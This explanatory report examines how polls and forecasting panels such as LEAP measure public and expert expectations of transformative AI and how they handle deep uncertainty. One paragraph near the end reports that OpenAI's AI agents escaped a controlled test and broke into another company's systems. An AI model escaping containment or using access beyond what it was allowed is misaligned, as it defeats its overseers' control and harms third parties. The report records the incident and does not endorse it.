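# Public expectations of transformative AI, and how forecasters deal with deep uncertainty about its social effects

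## Background: transformative AI, its magnitude, and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Pollsters, economists and forecasting organisations ask people whether they expect such AI, how soon, and whether they would welcome it. Respondents include the public, people who build or study AI, and superforecasters, who made unusually accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. Their answers differ considerably, and most cannot be checked yet because the questions mostly concern 2030, 2040 or later. Waiting would not fully resolve the uncertainty, because respondents also disagree about how AI would change a society.

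### Transformative AI, AGI and the near term

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used the term "transformative AI" since 2016 to identify the AI work it wants to fund. Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". His examples were systems that outperform humans in a wide array of jobs and systems that make major contributions to science or engineering. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, took up those examples but still found the definition hard to apply, because it is far from obvious how such advances would have to change the world to match the industrial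 revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Someone who pictures the industrial revolution as steam engines and cotton mills will count much smaller changes as transformative than someone who pictures its effects on incomes, population and where people live.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. The term describes what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on society, and AI could be either one without being the other. For example, a narrow system that sped up drug discovery tenfold might transform medicine without being AGI, while an AGI that regulators kept out of hospitals, courts and schools might change society less than its developers hoped.

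Surveys define AGI differently, and the definition can change the answer by years. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. For the April and May 2026 wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post gives another definition, in which the system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best performer in a field is much harder to outperform than a 90th-percentile professional,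 so a respondent could give a different year for each definition without contradiction.

In most of these surveys, "near-term" means by 2030 or by 2040. LEAP asks about AI's effect on society by 2040, and about whether AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Forecasters can base much of a 2030 forecast on systems that already exist, but a 2040 forecast also has to consider whether laws, business models and whole school cohorts will have adapted to the technology.

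### How fast AI has moved

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. A two-hour horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore means that the model succeeds at that rate on tasks that take professionals two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, and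 warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have risen too. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, just behind the leaders. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above what the earlier trend would have predicted. Progress may also be speeding up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate deserves some caution because,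 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Five answers that can come apart

Newspaper summaries of polls tend to conflate five things: whether people have heard of AI, whether they expect it to advance fast, how large an effect they expect it to have (its magnitude), whether they think that effect will be good or bad, and whether they are worried. Magnitude is the hardest to infer from the other four.

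Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a 52-year-old pharmacist. She uses a chatbot most days and follows the news about new models, so she has heard of AI. She expects the models to keep improving quickly. She also expects her pharmacy in 2040 to look much as it does now, because licensing rules, insurers and elderly customers change slowly. She would compare AI's importance to that of the credit card. She thinks AI will do some good on balance, but she is also very worried, because last year somebody cloned her voice and used it to talk her father out of his savings.

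Classifying Ruth as "worried", or as someone who expects rapid progress, would wrongly suggest that she expects upheaval. Her brother might have barely used AI, yet expect it to remake everything by 2040 and look forward to that. People can also worry about outcomes they think unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may lose sleep over it while thinking that the next couple of decades will most likely be fairly ordinary. LEAP sensibly uses separate questions for the size of AI's impact and for its benefit or harm. Answers to a single question on whether AI "worries" or "excites" people cannot be used to tell the two apart.

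### The Technological Richter Scale

To ask about magnitude alone, LEAP used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes Silver's account at length. The scale runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, and only the upper half is relevant to AI. A 5 is a product that matters within its own category, and Silver's example is a flavour of tortilla chip.

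| Level | Rank | Reference technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes at the bottom, the video recorder near the top |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards (low), social media (high) |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
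| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans (LEAP's example); AI taking over humanity's dominant position (Silver's) |

Agriculture is at level 9, so transformative AI corresponds roughly to level 9 and above. AI as important as the internet would be at level 8, which falls short of the definition. Experts in LEAP's 2026 wave put more weight on level 8 than on any other level.

The scale does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. Nuclear weapons are rated 9 because they were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity, and a 10 could be a catastrophe or a golden age. Mowshowitz reads Silver's chart as giving even odds of a good or bad outcome at level 10, but he thinks a good outcome is less likely than that.

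Silver borrowed from the seismologists' scale the idea that each step up is ten times as powerful and about ten times as rare. But no instrument measures social impact, and Silver defines his levels by examples, which people dispute, rather than by a unit. He placed the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz polled his readers, found that they ranked the blockchain below various 6s, and moved it down to a low 6 at best. The levels are therefore ranks, and arithmetic on ranks can mislead. Suppose one forecaster is certain of level 8 and another splits her probability equally between 7 and 9. Both have a mean of 8. If each step were tenfold, and a level 7 counted for 10 units of impact, the first would expect 100 units and the second 505. Average levels are still useful for seeing which way a group has moved, but the share of probability at "level 9 or above" is easier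 to interpret.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long questioned whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to one-off events. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as when an insurer has fire records for 100,000 houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A merchant wondering whether a new kind of shop will attract customers faces uncertainty in this sense.

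Knight observed that people in the merchant's position still use probabilities. They express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials, and then feel towards it as they would towards any other odds. He also thought one could partly get around the problem by grouping a person's judgements where the events themselves cannot be grouped, because the errors in those judgements then show some regularity. Forecasting tournaments rely on much the same idea, since a forecaster can build up a track record even if no two questions are alike.

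Later writers on policy needed a term for situations worse than the merchant's. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, spoke of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of these:

- the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to one another
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
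- how to value the possible outcomes

Their remedy was robust decision making, a search for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures without prior agreement on the odds. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, divides uncertainty into five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 2, analysts can describe the future with statistics. At level 3 they can only rank the possibilities by likelihood, at level 4 they can list them but not rank them, and at level 5 they know only that they do not know. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores is plausibly a level 2 problem. Forecasting society in 2040 looks more like level 4, for several reasons.

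Few people doubt that models do better on tests each quarter, but they disagree about how test results turn into finished work, and how finished work changes wages, science or politics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which relies on the company's own measurements, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate doubled in seven months, but agents inside a leading laboratory still failed at more than half of these tasks, even though METR reports much longer time horizons. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, stresses this shortfall and argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening. METR's latest results give him some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended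 tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend held for some capabilities, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Mowshowitz had argued, when GPT-4-level models were the best available, that level 8 was already assured and that any substantial advance beyond the next generation would lead to 9 and very probably on to 10. He and Naam disagree about how the world works, and one more data point will not settle that disagreement.

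Transformative AI also has no close precedent. Its definition refers to two revolutions, and Silver thinks one can count the level 9 technologies on one or two hands. These are too few cases to estimate a frequency, and they differ in nearly everything that matters for a forecast, including how long they took.

Forecasts about society, unlike weather forecasts, can also change what they predict, because people react to them. Suppose a respected panel predicts that AI will eliminate half of all junior legal jobs by 2035. In response, students avoid law school, firms hurry to automate or promise not to, and a legislature steps in. Whatever happens in 2035 is then partly a result of the prediction, and a forecast that was sound when the panel made it may look mistaken. Lempert and colleagues write that the people who live in the long-term future will unavoidably shape it through their decisions.

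Finally, people may disagree about values. Two people could agree that AI will halve working hours by 2040 but disagree about whether that would be good.

People disagree about whether anyone should state probabilities in such conditions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Climate researchers have had the same debate, where the standard reply, a fair one, is that if experts decline to give probabilities, everyone else will supply their own with less information.

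### How forecasters state a forecast

A probability forecast is a number for how likely an event is. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them should happen.

The median is the middle value. If five people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100, the median is 2035, but the mean is nearly 2049 because the last answer raises it. Surveys use medians at two stages. Each person can give a median year, by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the surveyor reports the median of those years.

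A range shows how unsure a forecaster is. If she gives the event a 25% chance of happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, her middle 50% range spans 26 years. A headline that gives only her median leaves out this spread.

A conditional forecast assumes that something else has happened: "if it rains, 90% that the match is off". An unconditional forecast takes in every way things might go, each weighted by its probability, so with a 20% chance of rain, and no other reason to cancel, the chance of losing the match is 18%. Reports of AI forecasts often lose the "if". In LEAP's 2026 wave the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. It is tempting to report that experts expect AGI by 2050 with even odds. The unconditional chance is nearer 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and even odds come some years later. (This is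 rough, since the two medians need not belong to the same people.)

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts once the outcomes are known. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who cannot get below 0.25 does no better than that. The score requires a known outcome, but even in 2040 no instrument will measure the level AI has reached on Silver's scale, and only people's judgments will be available. Forecasters sometimes settle a question by the later verdict of a panel, which they call intersubjective resolution, and LEAP's AGI question already works that way.

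## Opinion polls: what people have heard, expect and fear

Pollsters ask whether AI excites or worries people, whether it is developing too fast, whether it will destroy jobs and whether it might wipe out humanity. They seldom ask directly how large people expect AI's effects to be. Small differences in wording can change the results by tens of percentage points. The most detailed polling is American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

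How pollsters find their respondents also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research site Our World in Data. He accepted only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Careless or joking respondents probably explain much of that gap, and they inflate rare, extreme answers most. The British company YouGov, which has some of the longest-running questions on AI, relies on volunteers, so its trends are more informative than the percentages in any single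 poll.

### What people have heard

The share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls.

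These are people's own accounts of what they know, and a software engineer will mean something different by "a lot" than someone who has seen a few television items. Familiarity does not seem to reassure people either. YouGov polled 1,110 adults in late 2024 and found that 36% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, the share was 49%, according to MarketingProfs. The poll cannot show whether learning about AI makes people worry or worried people read more about it.

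### "Too fast" compared with what?

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about the pace of AI, and 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research institute NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC Center, 2026).

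People who say that AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its speed with the speed they find acceptable, so we can infer almost nothing from their answer about how much progress they expect. Someone who expects AGI within three years and thinks that legislators need ten will give that answer, and so will someone who expects little more from AI but resents talking to a chatbot when she rings her bank. An enthusiast who also expects AGI within three years may say the pace is about right.

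The party split supports this reading. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. This gap seems more likely to reflect disagreement about what pace is safe, or about who is in charge, than about how quickly software is improving. Pew's figures on regulation suggest that it matters who is in charge. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with a Republican president, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way.

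Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% do not show whether opinion changed between February and September, because the two polls recorded very different shares of undecided respondents. In Pew's poll, 16% said they were not sure. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, including the 27% for "about right" given in the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Among Pew respondents who expressed a view, 75% chose "too quickly", against 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The same data could therefore suggest stability or a ten-point fall, depending on how one treats the undecided.

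Quinnipiac University came closer to asking about speed itself when it telephoned 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026. A slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This suggests that many people had underestimated AI, but without knowing what they had expected, we can't tell by how much, or whether they have since raised their expectations for the next decade.

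Opinions about what to do are just as sensitive to the answers on offer. In September, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico and the London research firm Public First asked about a pause the same month. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% favoured one and 31% wanted development to continue unabated. A campaigner could therefore cite one poll to say that half the country wants a pause, and an opponent could cite the other to say that seven in ten do not want to stop.

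### Whether AI does more harm or good

All five of Roser's surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI overall. How negative they appear depends heavily on whether the pollster offers a middle option.

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (Pew Research Center, *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 2026). Gallup, which surveyed 3,270 adults in May for Bentley University, also allowed a middle answer. Quinnipiac did not allow one in its autumn poll (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), nor did Ipsos, which surveyed 2,545 adults on 9–13 October for ABC News and The Washington Post (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

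| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Use in daily life: concerned or excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 53% | none | 34% |
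| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | none | 42% |

The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, varying much more than the negative share. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, whether AI does more harm than good, within two months of each other in the spring. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% said more harm and 34% more good. In Gallup's, which also offered "equal amounts" as an answer, the share for harm was 16 points lower and the share for good 25 points lower. Some of this may be because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and Gallup about society. The middle answer seems to attract more lukewarm supporters than lukewarm critics. Strong opinions are also mostly negative. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

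By contrast, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that more Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than that it would make life worse (34.9%). The mention of science probably matters, because it brings medicine to mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found that only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over ten years, but 57% expected a positive impact on medical research. Still, more of the Wisconsin respondents expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%), and at least a fifth must have expected both.

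Pew's question on whether people are more concerned or excited about AI gives the best view of the trend, because its answer options have stayed the same since 2021 and its introduction has changed only slightly. The share more excited than concerned has fallen from 18% to 9% since 2021. The share more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed within two points of that since, even though models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026. Either people had already expected this progress, or their concern depends on other things.

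Opinions of AI have worsened most among young adults. Gallup found that the share of those aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. This age group also uses chatbots the most, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain dislike of AI.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

People have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs since 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. Quinnipiac recorded a steeper rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

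Gallup asked about ten years instead of 20 and got a higher figure, 79%. If people were forecasting carefully, more of them would presumably foresee job losses over 20 years than over ten, unless they thought employment would recover in the second decade. Another possible explanation for the gap is that 14% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. The figures give little sign that respondents adjust their answers to the length of the period, so it would be unwise to infer from them when people expect job losses to happen.

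People are much calmer about their own work. An international Ipsos poll found that 56% thought it not likely that AI would replace their own job. This figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's 64% of Americans in 2024, because Ipsos averaged over many countries and asked about a shorter period than Pew's 20 years. Together, the two polls don't show that people contradict themselves or expect misfortune to strike others, or even that the same people hold both beliefs.

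Quinnipiac's polls are better evidence, because they cover both questions in one country. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected fewer jobs, while 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned about AI and their own job (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, trend tables). If workers foresaw job losses as often as other adults did, at least 40% of them expected fewer jobs but were not worried about their own. These views are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, but nine in ten workers would still keep their jobs.

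Pollsters would have to ask how many jobs people expect to be lost to find out whether they are too optimistic about their own prospects, because "fewer" jobs could mean a loss of 1% or 60%. Personal worry is rising. The 30% in Quinnipiac's poll was up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which more workers thought AI would make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. These answers fit an expectation of modest change.

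### Human extinction

By the autumn of 2026, polls taken within about a month of one another had put the share of Americans who feared that AI might destroy humanity at 73%, 63% and 33%.

| Poll | What respondents rated | Headline share | Share giving the strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
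| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September, via The Blaze | Risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk | 37% a significant risk or almost certain |
| ABC News, 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% a high risk | 33% |

The wording explains some of the spread. Quinnipiac asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" "Could potentially" covers even remote possibilities, and a threat to survival need not end in extinction. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" can be very small. Politico and ABC News asked about the size of the risk. But in ordinary speech "risk" combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so people may consider a small chance of extinction a high risk.

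A respondent who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate, and Ipsos that it is high, or that it is not. She would say no if asked whether extinction is likely. The Argument, a political magazine, asked about likelihood when it polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

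The rest of the spread comes from which answers each headline counts. Quinnipiac's 73% includes people who are only "somewhat" concerned, and Politico's 63% includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk. ABC's 33% leaves out everyone below "high". (It probably combines "high" and "very high", since the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, described the poll's figure on job losses that way.) Counting only the strongest answers gives 38%, 37% and 33%, which narrows the gap from 40 points to five. Roughly a third of Americans give the most alarmed sort of answer in each poll, though the polls measure different things and the agreement may be partly luck.

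In Politico's online poll, 17% gave the most extreme answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That figure deserves some suspicion, because if Public First drew its sample from volunteers, as online pollsters often do, some of these respondents may have been clicking at random.

Naming AI may also raise the share of people who say they are concerned. In another 2026 poll, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. When YouGov asked about AI by name, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Naming AI should not produce higher figures, since AI is a technology and anyone who fears it should also fear "a technology". The comparison is only suggestive, because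 liberals are not the same group as Democrats and opinion may have shifted between the two polls. But it would fit a common finding in psychology that people judge a danger more probable when a question describes it more specifically.

People who worry about survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it.

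In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely without naming AI, about 2% did both, or roughly one in 14 of that 27%. Most of the voters who named AI therefore did not think extinction likely. Jain concludes that many voters don't care, but they may instead think that nothing can be done. A truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, mentioned the film *The Terminator* to the Associated Press and then said that he had no way of controlling what happened. Or perhaps respondents say "likely" to express distrust, and few of them would bet on extinction. These three explanations would produce the same poll results, but the 27% can be treated as a real expectation only under the first two.

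### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity, and company leaders then called for a slowdown. Several polls in the following weeks seemed to show that the public had become frightened. Only a few pollsters can check this by comparing answers to identical questions from before and after these events.

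Two Quinnipiac polls offer the cleanest comparison. In March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 20 September, 39% said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which gives the difference between two polls a margin of around four. August is also a poor baseline, since some of the news had already broken by then.

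Other polling series end too early to measure any effect of the autumn's warnings. Pew last asked about concern and excitement in late June. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people twice in 2026, which makes small shifts easier to detect. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, with a larger rise among Republicans (53% to 58%) than Democrats (77% to 80%). Those interviews ended on 19 July, so they mostly show that this view was already becoming more common before the warnings.

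YouGov has the most useful series of polls on extinction because it has asked for years how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In a 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36%, although AI had improved a good deal in the meantime. Concern was rising again in 2025, while the share of people who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell (YouGov, 2025). Between 2023 and autumn 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If alarming news had driven the overall increase, one would expect conservatives to have become at least a little more concerned. Politics is the likelier cause, given that President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Because concern was already rising in 2025, the series also cannot show how much the events of 2026 added.

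YouGov headlined its Economist poll of 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain after the same run of warnings, in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Fear of catastrophe may have risen while people's overall opinion of AI has not changed. Polls that repeated identical questions are consistent with this, but they establish only that overall opinion moved by a few points at most.

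### Concern and expected magnitude

In the ABC poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, and almost the same share, 34%, saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so easier everyday tasks are among the safest predictions one can make about AI. The two figures are absurd as probabilities and make more sense as expressions of attitude. Someone who dislikes AI agrees with bad statements about it and doesn't agree with good ones, whatever she thinks will happen.

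Even sincere concern is often about ordinary harms. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% that economic inequality would increase. Pew found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Widespread fraud and hacking could occur with AI at level 7 on Silver's scale.

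People can worry about AI without having a high opinion of what it can do. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI was better or worse than people at various tasks, including driving and giving medical and financial advice. In both years they rated it worse at every task, though by 2026 more of them thought it was about as good as a person. The same survey found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Respondents may expect AI to improve a lot, or they may expect employers to replace people with inferior AI because it is cheaper. The second expectation would imply a much smaller transformation.

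Answers in the middle are also hard to interpret. In Pew's February poll, 31% expected AI's impact on society over 20 years to be equally positive and negative. That group could include people who expect both cures for cancer and mass unemployment, as well as people who think AI will hardly matter.

Some polls do ask about the size of the change. Ipsos, for example, asks people in many countries whether AI will profoundly change their daily lives in the next three to five years. This question separates expected change from concern, but respondents decide for themselves what counts as profound. In 2008, a teenager could reasonably have said yes to the same question about social media, which Silver ranks as a 7.

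## The same forecasting questions put to the public and to experts

LEAP's researchers ask experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numbers, and nearly every question has a date and a written rule for settling the answer. This leaves less room for interpretation than most polls do. If two groups give different figures for the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide in 2030, it is unlikely to be because they understood the question differently.

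### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) sought the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult. They listed about 4,000 people: heavily cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Roughly 7% completed a survey. Some additions, including people whom other invitees recommended, brought the panel to 339 experts: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

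Few people accepted, so those who did may well be unrepresentative. Among the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, compared with 14% of the people on the original lists. Only 8% worked at the leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% on the lists. When Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to people with effective altruism ties and more to laboratory employees, their main results hardly changed.

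The 60 superforecasters mostly come from the top 2% of participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 29 for the median member of the public.

Most of the roughly 1,400 members of the public group had already taken part in the institute's earlier studies through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people answer surveys for pay. Murphy and colleagues first invited about 2,600 people who had stuck with demanding projects lasting several weeks. They then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people without a degree, because the first round had brought in too few. Finally, they weighted the answers so that the group matched the American population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. For example, if people over 65 made up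 5% of a sample but 20% of the country, each of their answers would count four times.

Weighting corrects only for the traits used to compute the weights, such as age and party. A retired electrician who signs up for weeks of online forecasting may see AI quite differently from one who never would, and giving the first man's answers more weight does not add the second man's views to the sample. The weights barely changed the public's median forecasts, so the traits they cover seem to matter little here. But we can't use the weights to test whether willingness to take long surveys affects the forecasts.

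LEAP's public participants probably like AI more than the wider public does. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of them expected AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. In Pew's February poll, only 16% expected a positive impact on society over the same period. The answer options may account for much of the difference, since a middle option tends to attract people who are only mildly positive. In the rest of this section, "the public" means LEAP's public participants.

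### How large an impact by 2040

LEAP asks respondents how much net impact AI will have had on society by the end of 2040, measured on Silver's scale. They divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 according to how likely they think each level is. In the summer of 2025, experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or above, and the public gave 43%. Silver puts electricity and the internet at level 8. For level 9 or above, which corresponds roughly to transformative AI, experts gave 32% and the public 22%.

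The institute asked again in April and May 2026. It compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times, so the rise in their mean forecasts cannot be due to new recruits.

| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

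To see how a spread of probabilities becomes a mean, take a forecaster who puts 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, as the experts did on average in 2026. That leaves 30% for the lower levels. Suppose she puts 21% on level 7, 8% on level 6 and 1% on level 5 (these three figures are invented). Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives her mean:

(5 × 0.01) + (6 × 0.08) + (7 × 0.21) + (8 × 0.35) + (9 × 0.24) + (10 × 0.11) = 8.06

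Another forecaster might put 94% on level 8 and 6% on level 9, which also gives a mean of 8.06. He and the first forecaster have the same score, but they disagree greatly about how likely transformative AI is. She gives it a 35% chance, and he gives it 6%.

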